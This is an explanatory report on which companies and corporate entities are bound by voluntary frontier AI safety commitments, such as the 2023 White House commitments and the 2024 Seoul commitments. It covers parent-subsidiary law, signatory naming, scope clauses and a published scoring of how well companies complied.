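# Which company signs voluntary frontier AI commitments, and what the signature covers

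## Companies, groups and signatures

Voluntary frontier AI commitments are safety promises that AI developers make to governments, or at a government's invitation, without being legally required to. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Developers mostly promise to take certain steps around the release of such a model, such as testing it for dangerous capabilities, protecting its files from theft, and reporting publicly on what it can and cannot do. The White House collected the first major set of commitments in July 2023, and the British and South Korean governments collected another at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The European Union published a Code of Practice in July 2025, and the White House introduced an accord in September 2026.

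A signatory is any organisation that has agreed to such a commitment according to the published list, whether or not anyone signed a document. The lists tend to use short names such as "Google" or "xAI", and some of those names stand for several companies. For example, the company that trains a group's AI models might promise to test them before release. A sister company, with the same owner but its own staff, might then release a model that it trained itself and hardly tested. Under ordinary company law, no promise has been broken, because only the first company made one and it tested its own models. Many people who had read about the promise in a newspaper would say it had been broken, because they thought the whole group had made it.

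### The parts of a corporate group

A legal entity is a company or other body that can itself own property, make contracts and be sued. When one company controls another, usually by owning most of its shares, the controlling company is the parent and the other is its subsidiary. Two subsidiaries of the same parent are sister companies, and a parent and all the companies it controls form a corporate group. "Affiliate" is a looser term that includes a company's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies.

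A division has no legal existence of its own. It may have a chief executive and several thousand staff, but when it rents an office, the tenant is the company it belongs to. An AI lab, the part of a group that trains its most capable models, can be either a division or a subsidiary, and its name seldom shows which. Legally, a lab's promise is made by the whole company if the lab is a division, but only by the lab itself if it is a subsidiary. If the two sister companies in the example had been divisions of one company, the company that made the promise would also have released the untested model, and the only question left would be whether the wording covered both divisions' models.

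How much ownership amounts to control varies from one body of law to another. *Definitions of terms* (2011), a rule of the US securities regulator, the SEC, defines control as the "power to direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company, whether through votes, a contract or other means. A parent with 40 per cent of the votes and a contract that lets it run the business can therefore qualify, although the SEC reserves the term "majority-owned subsidiary" for holdings above half. The FTC, the US competition and consumer agency, traces control up a chain of owners. In one of its examples, corporation A owns all of B, and B holds 75 per cent of C. A is the "ultimate parent entity" because it controls B directly and C through B, and nobody controls A. An ultimate parent can also be an individual. Where two groups each own half of a joint venture, the FTC counts both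 as ultimate parents. If such a venture trained models and only one parent had promised to test them, it would be hard to say whether the promise applied.

The most important rule is that each company in a group answers for its own obligations. English law settled this in the 1890s, after the bootmaker Aron Salomon turned his business into a company and took 20,001 of its 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the House of Lords held that its creditors could not make him pay its debts. American law is much the same. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court called it a general principle that a parent "is not liable for the acts of its subsidiaries". *Is a parent company liable for the actions of a subsidiary?*, by the legal research company Alexi, reproduces the passage from a later federal judgment. That judgment also treats activities such as monitoring a subsidiary's performance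 and setting general policies and procedures as normal for an investor. By that reasoning, a parent does not become answerable for what each subsidiary does merely by writing one AI safety policy for the whole group.

The rule has exceptions. The Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998), issued on the day of the *Bestfoods* ruling, stressed that a parent may still be liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant if it becomes involved in operating the plant. Courts can also hold a parent liable when the subsidiary acts as its agent or is its "alter ego", with no real separate existence. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cross-border guide to parent company liability for foreign subsidiaries* describes the threshold as high, and mentions that US courts have dismissed entire cases because the claimant sued the parent but not the subsidiary.

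All of this concerns debts and damage, and a voluntary commitment may create no legal obligation, but the rule is still a fair guide to which company has made the commitment. If a man who held all but six of his company's shares did not owe its debts, it is hard to argue that a company must keep a promise because its sister company made it.

### HoldCo, LabCo, AppCo and NewCo

In this invented example, HoldCo owns LabCo, which trains AI models, and AppCo, which sells products to the public and has recently trained a model. A year later HoldCo buys NewCo, which also trains models, and keeps it as a third subsidiary under its old name. The rest of the group uses the brand "Hold". In a one-sentence commitment, signatories promise to test their frontier models before release. The table shows whether anyone has promised to test each company's models.

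| Whose model? | LabCo signs | HoldCo signs | The list shows only "Hold" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabCo's | Yes | Only if the promise extends to companies that HoldCo controls | Yes, on any sensible reading |
| AppCo's | No | Only if the promise extends to companies that HoldCo controls | Only if "Hold" means the whole group |
| NewCo's, after the purchase | No, unless NewCo had signed for itself | Only if the promise extends to companies that HoldCo buys later | Doubtful while NewCo keeps its own name |

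LabCo's signature gives the clearest answers, but only while its models and researchers stay at LabCo. If LabCo trains a model and AppCo builds it into a phone app, LabCo can argue that it didn't release the model, and AppCo can argue that it never signed. The text can close that gap by applying the commitments to every model the signatory develops, whoever releases it. Reorganisation is harder to guard against. HoldCo could move LabCo's researchers to AppCo, leaving the commitments with a company that no longer trains models.

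HoldCo's signature raises a different difficulty, because HoldCo trains no models. Read literally, its promise about "their frontier models" covers nothing. The more natural reading is that HoldCo has promised to use its control over LabCo and AppCo to get their models tested, which it can do because it chooses their directors. On that reading, if AppCo released an untested model, HoldCo would be in breach, but AppCo would not, because it promised nothing. Similar mismatches occur in practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 commitments asked for security around model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from some companies that largely do not develop models. The paper recommends that governments write commitments for specific companies, or for one layer of the supply chain,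 and make clear which companies belong to it.

A few extra words would settle most of HoldCo's case. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that assesses AI companies on safety, reports that a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit at the head of OpenAI, governs the practices of "all of OpenAI, including OpenAI Group", which is the for-profit company. That phrase describes the scope of an internal committee, not a promise to a government, but a commitment could use similar wording. NewCo's case would need a further phrase to specify which subsidiaries are covered, because "HoldCo and its subsidiaries" could mean those HoldCo had on the day it signed or those it has at the time of a release.

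A signature that gives only a brand name is the hardest case, because "Hold" is not a company. It could mean HoldCo, LabCo, both, or everyone who trades under the name. Going by the name would also, oddly, leave NewCo uncovered until HoldCo rebranded it as Hold.

Real lists are similarly loose about company names. The UK government's press release announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), lists one signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", the second name being that of Google's lab. The text of the commitments, archived in AGORA, a collection of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists only "Google". A tracker by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the signatory as "Google DeepMind". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a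 non-profit that evaluates AI models, also uses "Google DeepMind" in its list of twelve companies with published safety policies. A separate overview by the Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the lab as "Part of Google, a public for-profit company", although the publicly traded shares are those of Alphabet, Google's parent. Neither the press release nor the archived text gives a registered company name for this signatory.

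The looseness did no harm in the one dispute where it might have. In July 2025 a parliamentary question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), asked the British government about Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and mentioned its discussions with Google DeepMind. The following month a group of parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing the model without key safety information. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) puts their number at 60, while PauseAI, the campaign group that published their open letter, gives 63 in *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The letter is addressed to the head of the lab, but Lord Browne of Ladyton, commenting on the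 same page, complained of "leading companies like Google". Either name was adequate because the model belonged to Google and came from its lab. It is not obvious that either would cover a frontier model released by Waymo, the robotaxi company that Alphabet also owns.

### What a signature can do

Wang and colleagues observe that voluntary measures have no penalties for non-compliance and often no mechanism for monitoring, and that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. The identity of the signatory still matters because a signature can have three effects, though few commitments have all of them. A signatory that breaks its public promise can expect bad press and hostile questions from legislators. The signature is also a public statement about how the company behaves, and consumer law may treat a false statement as deception.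 Under the EU's AI Act, signing can be a recognised way for a model's "provider", roughly the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, to show compliance with binding law.

Political damage falls on whatever name the public recognises, even if it is only a brand. Consumer agencies, courts and regulators checking compliance need a legal entity. A list of brand names may therefore be adequate for political purposes but poor for legal ones.

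### Four questions for each instrument

The reach of the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU Code and the 2026 accord depends in each case on the answers to four questions:

1. Who is named: a brand, a lab, a parent or a particular legal entity?
2. Who signed, and with what authority?
3. Which models does the promise cover?
4. What does the text provide for when the group changes?

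A company acts through its directors and officers. LabCo's chief executive can commit LabCo, but that post alone gives no power to commit HoldCo or AppCo. Press releases seldom show who had authority to commit which company. The UK government printed supportive quotations beside its list of Seoul signatories, including ones from Amazon's general counsel, Zhipu's chief executive and an xAI safety adviser. These quotations show that the companies wanted their support on record, but not who agreed to the commitments or for which entity.

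Which models a commitment covers can depend on which company made it. When eight more companies joined the White House commitments in September 2023, according to Wang and colleagues, the White House redefined the scope as models more powerful than the most advanced one "produced by the company making the commitment". Suppose LabCo and AppCo belong to the same group, and on some measure of capability LabCo's best model scores 90 and AppCo's scores 50. AppCo then releases a model that scores 70. If AppCo is the company making the commitment, the commitment covers the new model because it is more powerful than AppCo's previous best. If the whole group is, the commitment does not cover the new model because it is less powerful than LabCo's best. Reading "company" broadly therefore excludes the model, even though it sounds like the stricter choice.

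Parent companies buy, sell and merge companies and move staff between them, often within a year or two of signing a commitment. If HoldCo buys NewCo's shares, NewCo remains a legal entity and its commitments stay in place. If HoldCo instead hires NewCo's researchers and buys its computers, but not the company itself, the law of succession between companies determines whether NewCo's commitments pass to HoldCo, unless the commitments have a clause that covers this.

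## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth on 26 July 2024.

Under the first four of the eight commitments, companies have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who report flaws. Under the other four, they develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on significant new models, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

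### Who is named and whether anyone signed

The commitments exist in two versions, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) and *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023). Neither includes any signatory's name, and both refer only to "companies making this commitment" or "companies". The names appear only in the White House's press announcements, which use their everyday forms. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the first seven as "Amazon", "Google" and so on. *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the second round, shortens Stability AI to "Stability".

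Neither version has a space for signatures. When Apple joined, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that the company "has signed onto" the commitments, but this seems to be a figure of speech, since the announcement does not mention a signed document. There was apparently no signing ceremony in July 2023 either. Smith (2023), the reporter in the room, writes in *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023* that the president spoke for five and a half minutes and left without answering questions, and that the executives followed him out.

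Journalists had to supply the full company names themselves, and they chose different ones for Google. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) lists the parent company, "Alphabet Inc.", among the companies that committed. A year later, Konnath (2024), in *Apple Commits To White House Guidelines For Responsible AI*, named its subsidiary, "Google LLC". If Alphabet made the promise, there is at least an argument that it covers Waymo and Alphabet's other businesses, but there is hardly any if Google LLC made it. The White House's list uses "Google", which is closer to "Google LLC", but whoever wrote the list may never have thought about the difference.

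The problem is smaller for Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, because their brand names are also the names of the parent companies, but it is still unclear whether each parent was promising on behalf of its subsidiaries. The White House was also imprecise about nationality. In 2024 it called the first fifteen signatories "leading U.S. AI companies", although Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto and Stability AI in London.

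Neither version of the commitments mentions subsidiaries, affiliates or parent companies, and neither has a provision for a signatory that buys another company, sells part of itself or wants to withdraw. In September, officials added a sentence recognising that a company's responsibilities vary with its role in developing AI. A company that only builds products on others' models could use that to justify doing less, but the sentence does not address ownership.

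### Who came to the White House

The best evidence of who spoke for each company in July 2023 is a note to *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Office of the Federal Register's official record of the president's speech. The White House also gave reporters an attendance list on the day of the speech, which Smith copied into his pool report. The two sources do not always give the same job titles.

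| Company | Representative | Post in the official record | Title on the attendance list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Adam Selipsky | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | CEO of Amazon Web Services |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic, PBC | CEO of Anthropic |
| Google | Kent Walker | President of global affairs, Google Inc. | President of Google |
| Inflection | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive and cofounder, Inflection AI | CEO of Inflection AI |
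| Meta | Nick Clegg | President of global affairs, Meta | President of Meta |
| Microsoft | Brad Smith | Vice chair and president, Microsoft Corp. | President of Microsoft |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman | President and cofounder, OpenAI | President of OpenAI |

Amazon was the only company to send the head of a unit. Selipsky ran its cloud business, which sells access to Titan, one of the models the White House named in the July text, so he was a sensible choice. His authority was over the cloud business, but the White House listed "Amazon", and the promise probably also covers models trained elsewhere in the company, including any trained by the people who make Alexa. Wang and colleagues include Amazon among the companies that later published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, which suggests that Amazon regarded the promise as its own.

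For Google, the possible gap is instead at the parent company, Alphabet. An executive with posts at both a parent and its subsidiary could in principle commit either, but the official record lists Walker with a post at Google (under "Google Inc.", an older form of Google LLC's name) and none at Alphabet. The attendance list shortened his title and Clegg's, which made two executives responsible for dealing with governments sound like the heads of their companies.

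Most of the seven companies did not send their chief executive in July. The White House (2023) listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among the guests at an earlier AI meeting on 4 May, but of the four companies at that meeting, only Anthropic sent its chief executive again in July. The others did not necessarily take the promise less seriously, since a board can authorise a president as easily as a chief executive to commit the company. But the White House published nothing about the representatives' authority to commit their companies, and its announcements do not name a representative for any of the nine companies that joined later.

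### What the companies told the public

In its own announcement, a company could have made the commitments on behalf of its whole group, which would have settled which entities they covered. OpenAI did not do this in *Moving AI governance forward*, which reprinted the White House's list, including the word "companies".

Eight signatories had published something about their conduct under the commitments by the time Wang and colleagues reviewed them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The researchers' criticisms concern the evidence the companies gave. Meta, for instance, counted the public release of information about its models as "information sharing", which the researchers treat as a separate duty to share non-public information. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people to report security flaws, but did not specify that it covered the company's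 AI systems. The researchers praise Anthropic for a web page that lists the steps it has taken beside each commitment. The paper does not mention any company that claimed to make the commitments for a whole corporate group, or any that limited them to one part of it.

### Which models are covered

Both versions open with a scope clause that applies wherever the commitments "mention particular models". Five of the eight do, through phrases such as "models within scope". These five cover red-teaming, protecting model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking AI-generated content, and public reports. The other three, on sharing information, researching risks to society, and using AI to address social problems, apply to the company generally.

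In July the clause limited the five to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. Every product on the market that day was therefore exempt. It isn't clear what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the clause covers any model stronger than the best of that summer, a level that is now easy to exceed. If it means the day of release, the clause covers only a model that beats all its rivals, and a developer that always stays slightly behind the leader never has to do anything. Under either reading, the test is the same for every company. If LabCo and AppCo, the sister companies in the earlier example, both released models, the test would be the same whichever of them had signed.

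In September the White House changed the standard for comparison to the committing company's own best model, so it began to matter which company in a group had made the commitment. The new standard is also hard to apply to companies that mostly don't build models, such as Palantir and Scale AI. Wang and colleagues had to assess these two on products, Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan, because neither had a main model. A company with no "most advanced model" has nothing to compare a new one with. Perhaps its first model would be covered automatically, or perhaps none would be until its second.

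It is also unclear which version applies to which company. The September text does not state that it replaces the July one. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified" the scope, which implies a single set of commitments with a new clause, but OpenAI's page reproduces the old clause. The September version would cover a new Google model that was better than Google's previous best but worse than GPT-4, while the July version would exempt it. Apple joined when both texts existed, and the announcement does not specify which one it accepted. The five model commitments would apply to Apple only after it overtook the whole industry under the July clause, but as soon as it improved on its own work under the September one.

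### Scoring the promises

Wang and colleagues (2025) made the only comprehensive attempt to find out whether companies kept these commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 companies. Two team members separately scored each of the resulting 480 decisions and agreed on 363, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team discussed the others. They attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. It's hard to judge, for example, what a company must do to be "protecting children".

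The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company that did everything in private would score badly. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reports requires companies to publish such evidence.

For indicators that concern a model, they looked at one "flagship" per company, meaning its most prominent or capable one in their judgment.

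| Company | Joined | Flagship model or product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | o1 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Phi-4 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | Nova | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Llama 3.3 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | Granite 3.0 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Nemotron-4 340B | 50% |
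| Salesforce | September 2023 | XGen | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | AIP | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | Command R+ | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | Donovan | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | Firefly Image 3 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | Inflection 3.0 / Pi 3.0 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | Apple Intelligence models | 13% |

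The average score was 53 per cent. The first seven companies averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were closer to the commitments. If so, the scores are weak evidence about whether signing changed any company's behaviour.

The paper's text gives Palantir and Scale AI 37 per cent each, but its detailed table, which agrees with the reported averages, gives the 47 and 40 per cent shown above. The average score for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the abstract and 23 per cent in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which receives no points for this commitment in one place and the full three in another.

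Companies also scored points for commitments that did not apply to them. Anthropic, for example, received all four points for marking AI-generated sound and images because it made neither. Those four points add 13 percentage points to a company's total score, and Apple's total score was 13%.

Inflection shows the effect most clearly. Microsoft had hired away most of its staff in March 2024, nine months before the cut-off date, but the paper treats it as the same signatory throughout. Inflection earned 11 of the 30 points. Four were for not generating sound or images, and another four rest entirely on documents from 2023. One of those four is for a safety team with the authority to block malicious users, but a 2023 document is weak evidence that the team still existed at the end of 2024. According to Wang and colleagues, Inflection was the only one of the first seven companies that did not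 respond when MIT Technology Review asked about their progress in 2024.

The paper scores groups with several businesses under the brand on the White House's list. A watermarking tool from Google DeepMind counts towards Google, and documents from Amazon Web Services count towards Amazon. Where companies depend on each other's models, the paper draws the boundary between them inconsistently, though each choice is defensible. On sharing information with government, it separates Microsoft's own models from the OpenAI models that Microsoft resells through its cloud service. On marking AI-generated content, it credits Microsoft for a tool that identifies images made with OpenAI's DALL-E through that same service.

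This kind of scoring can show that a named company published evidence about its best-known model, but not whether the company's other divisions and subsidiaries behaved in the same way, because nobody looked at their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models other than the flagships may be in scope, and they saw signs of the problem at company level. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The flagships may themselves be out of scope. Microsoft's Phi-4 is deliberately small, and it would be strange to call it more powerful than the industry frontier, so the July clause may not have applied to it. To measure coverage, someone would have to list every model released by each company in a corporate group, decide which were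 in scope, and look for a report on each one.

Commitments can be written to make that easier. Wang and colleagues point to a separate set that the White House collected in 2024 on sexual images made or shared without consent. In that set, they note, Meta and Microsoft have different obligations that reflect the platforms each company runs.

### Whether the commitments are still in force

The commitments have no expiry date. The companies "intend" them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", which is weaker than promising to keep them until then. *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as non-binding. Fortune (2023) reported that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

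The commitments outlasted, at least formally, Biden's executive order on AI, which built on them and was rescinded in 2025. Wang and colleagues write that they "were not undone" when the order was rescinded. That is a reasonable conclusion, because a president can revoke his predecessor's order but not a promise that companies made. The other evidence is thin. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, lists their status as "adopted", but its last recorded change is from September 2023, so it omits Apple, which signed later.

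A signatory could argue that the condition for ending the commitments has been met, since the clause does not specify whose regulations count and the EU's AI Act covers some of the same issues. The White House probably meant American law, because the administration promised in its introduction to the July text to take executive action and pursue bipartisan legislation. But a company could stop following the commitments without making this argument. The text contains no procedure for leaving, and the White House pages that list the signatories are archived and no longer updated, so the list would not change.

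## The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It published several lists of companies, and the names varied from list to list, but it did not collect a set of company promises like the White House's.

In September 2023 the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to describe their safety policies in nine areas. One was "responsible capability scaling", meaning deciding in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify if they appear, and at what level of dangerous capability to slow down or pause. The safety frameworks that companies later promised in Seoul rest on the same idea. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) links to policies from seven companies. Its press release of the same day, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*,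 lists only six, omitting Inflection.

The government also published a list of attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), and a statement on the session about testing models, *Safety Testing* (2023). The names used for Google and Amazon changed between these documents, and again between Bletchley and Seoul.

| Document | Date | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety policies | 27 October 2023 | Google DeepMind | Amazon |
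| List of attendees | 31 October 2023 | Google DeepMind and Google, as separate entries | Amazon Web Services |
| Statement on testing | 2 November 2023 | Google and Google DeepMind, as separate entries | Amazon Web Services |
| Seoul press release | 21 May 2024 | Google / Google DeepMind | Amazon |
| Text of the Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | Google | Amazon |

The separate entries probably reflect who sent delegates. The attendance list puts Cohere among the companies and its research arm, Cohere for AI, under academia and civil society. But listing both "Google" and "Google DeepMind" implies that the first does not include the second. If the Seoul text followed that convention, "Google" alone would leave out the lab that trains Google's best models, which can't have been the intention.

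The statement on testing lists ten companies from nine groups. It records only that governments and companies "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release, and Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet done so. The government's statement does not identify the four, so readers cannot tell from it which company owed access to which model.

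### Who agreed

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text refers to "the undersigned organisations", but the copy archived by AGORA has no signatures, only a list of names under the governments' announcement. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the summit's meetings as mostly virtual, so there may have been no occasion for signing.

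The supportive quotations in the UK government's press release are the nearest thing to evidence of who spoke for each signatory. Thirteen of the sixteen organisations supplied one, and Mistral AI, Naver and Samsung Electronics did not. Google's came from Tom Lue, general counsel of Google DeepMind, although the final text lists the signatory as "Google". The quotation from G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, came from its "Group CTO", a title that at least suggests a group-wide role. Inflection's came from Reid Hoffman, whom the government described as a co-founder.

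The press release calls all sixteen signatories "companies", although the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, and British officials had listed it under academia and civil society at the Bletchley summit. The commitments use "organisations", which suits TII better but has no fixed legal meaning. It could refer to a single legal entity, a lab inside one, or a whole corporate group.

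### What they promised

The organisations undertook "to develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly" and to show how by publishing a safety framework, focused on severe risks, before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under the eight numbered paragraphs that set out the details, signatories assess the risks of their models, including before release, and decide at what point a risk would be intolerable. They explain how they will keep risks below that point, and if they can't, they do not develop or deploy the model at all. They also keep improving these methods, assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on it, and explain what part outsiders play.

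The text also lists "best practices" that cover the same subjects as the eight White House commitments, in the same order, from red-teaming to using AI on the world's greatest challenges. Ten of the organisations that eventually joined the Seoul list had already made the White House commitments, but the others, including Mistral, Naver and Zhipu, had not.

The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the governments define as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition includes models that only match the industry's best, while the July 2023 White House clause covered only models that surpassed them. Under both texts, whether a model counts does not depend on which company in a group signed.

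The definition is harder to apply to a model with uneven abilities. *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) claims that HyperCLOVA X, the main model of the South Korean internet company Naver, had reasoning in Korean "unparalleled by any existing closed and open-source models". For core skills, it claims only that the model was on a par with other proficient models built mainly for English. By its makers' own account, HyperCLOVA X was frontier AI if exceeding the best models at one kind of task is enough, but probably not if a model must match them at every kind.

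### Which models are "theirs"

Because of the word "their", the commitments cover only a signer's own models and systems. A cloud company that merely hosts another developer's model has therefore made no promise about that model. But an app built on a model is a system. If AppCo, the sister company in the earlier example, had signed and then built a phone app on LabCo's model, AppCo would have to assess the app if it was capable enough to count as frontier AI.

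Signatories must assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including, "as appropriate", before and during training. LabCo therefore can't avoid the commitments by training a model and leaving AppCo to release it.

It is less clear what happens when LabCo signs and AppCo trains a model of its own. For a single company, "their models" are the models it trains, owns and sells under its name. Within a group, one company may train a model, another may own it, and the parent's brand may be on the product. There are at least three ways to read the commitments in that situation:

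- **Named organisation only.** The promise covers models that the listed organisation itself develops or deploys. This follows the ordinary rule that each company answers for its own obligations, and it fits a text that does not mention subsidiaries or affiliates. Some names on the list are also quite specific, such as "Samsung Electronics" rather than "Samsung".
- **Whole brand.** The promise covers everything the public would associate with the name. It was a political promise, announced to the public in everyday names, and the danger from a model does not depend on which subsidiary trained it. Readers have mostly treated the list this way. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which tracks the frameworks that followed, accepts one from Google DeepMind although the signatory is "Google".
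- **Everything the named organisation controls.** A parent can direct its subsidiaries, so their models are in a practical sense its models too. It can't direct its own parent or its sisters, so the promise does not reach them.

The sixth paragraph, on accountability, is the only one about how signatories organise themselves. They must develop and keep reviewing "internal accountability and governance frameworks", and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources. The word "internal" is hard to apply when a parent signs and a subsidiary trains the models. The parent can then meet the commitment properly only by giving people at the subsidiary responsibilities or by supervising them closely. The paragraph does not require the parent to identify the companies involved. However, signatories must be publicly transparent about how they implement the paragraph, except where that would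 increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information, and it would be hard to argue that either exception covers a list of subsidiaries.

### The twenty signatories

On 7 February 2025, the UK government added Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, to the list (MLex, 2025). The deadline for publishing a safety framework was the Paris summit the following week.

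The table classifies all twenty signatories by their status when they joined. "Independent" means that no larger company controlled the lab at that time. The countries listed for the first sixteen come from TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

| Name on the list | Country | Kind of organisation | Who trained its main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | US | Listed parent | Amazon's own AI teams (Titan) |
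| Anthropic | US | Independent lab | Anthropic (Claude) |
| Cohere | Canada | Independent lab | Cohere (Command) |
| Google | US | Operating subsidiary of Alphabet | Google DeepMind (Gemini) |
| G42 | UAE | Unlisted parent | Its subsidiary Inception, with partners (Jais) |
| IBM | US | Listed parent | IBM's research division (Granite) |
| Inflection AI | US | Independent lab | Inflection (Inflection-2.5) |
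| Meta | US | Listed parent | Meta's own AI teams (Llama) |
| Microsoft | US | Listed parent | Microsoft's own research teams (Phi) |
| Mistral AI | France | Independent lab | Mistral (Mistral Large) |
| Naver | South Korea | Listed parent | Its subsidiary Naver Cloud (HyperCLOVA X) |
| OpenAI | US | Independent lab under a non-profit parent | OpenAI (GPT-4) |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Listed parent | Its research unit, Samsung Research (Gauss) |
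| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | State research institute | The institute (Falcon) |
| xAI | US | Independent lab, which has since changed owners | xAI (Grok) |
| Zhipu.ai | China | Independent lab | Zhipu (GLM) |
| Nvidia | US | Listed parent | Nvidia's own research teams (Nemotron) |
| Magic | US | Independent lab | Magic (LTM) |
| MiniMax | China | Independent lab | MiniMax (MiniMax-01) |
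| 01.AI | China | Independent lab | 01.AI (Yi) |

For the ten independent labs, the three readings gave the same answer on the day they joined, because the lab was nearly the whole business. Seven signatories are publicly traded parent companies, and G42 is an unlisted one. For these eight, the answer depends on whether the parent signed on behalf of its subsidiaries. Google is the only name that clearly refers to a subsidiary with large sister companies.

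Under the commitments, risk assessments should take account of outside evaluations as appropriate, including those by the signatory's "home government". TII is unusual because its home government is also, in effect, its owner, so a test by the Emirati authorities would be much less independent than a British test of an American model.

### Google and Alphabet's other companies

Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2024, its annual report to the SEC, describes the company as a collection of businesses, the largest of which is Google. It reports Google's results in two segments and groups "all non-Google businesses", including Waymo, as Other Bets. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 also places Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs, among the Other Bets. The Other Bets "operate as independent companies", and some have their own boards and outside investors.

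Reading "Google" as a brand would probably not bring these companies in, because Alphabet calls them non-Google businesses, and Waymo and Isomorphic trade under their own names. Google does not control its sister companies either. If Isomorphic trained a frontier model, all three readings would probably leave it outside Google's promise. The promise would cover Isomorphic only if Alphabet had made it and included its subsidiaries. Alphabet's annual reports define "Alphabet", "we" and similar terms to include "Alphabet Inc. and its subsidiaries", unless the context indicates otherwise.

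The signature could arguably cover all of Alphabet. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, so the head of the signatory could have given instructions to the whole group. Alphabet has also centralised some of its AI research, including work on "the frontier models that serve our businesses", and reports it at group level rather than under Google's segments. If the research serves all the businesses, perhaps the commitments should cover them all too. However, this supports covering Gemini wherever the group uses it, but not necessarily a new model that Waymo trains for itself.

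The accounting seems to be weak evidence that Gemini is Alphabet's model and not one of Google's, because a reporting segment is a category in the accounts and does not show who employs the researchers or owns the model. The press release also names Google DeepMind alongside Google, so the British government, at least, understood the commitments to cover the lab's models.

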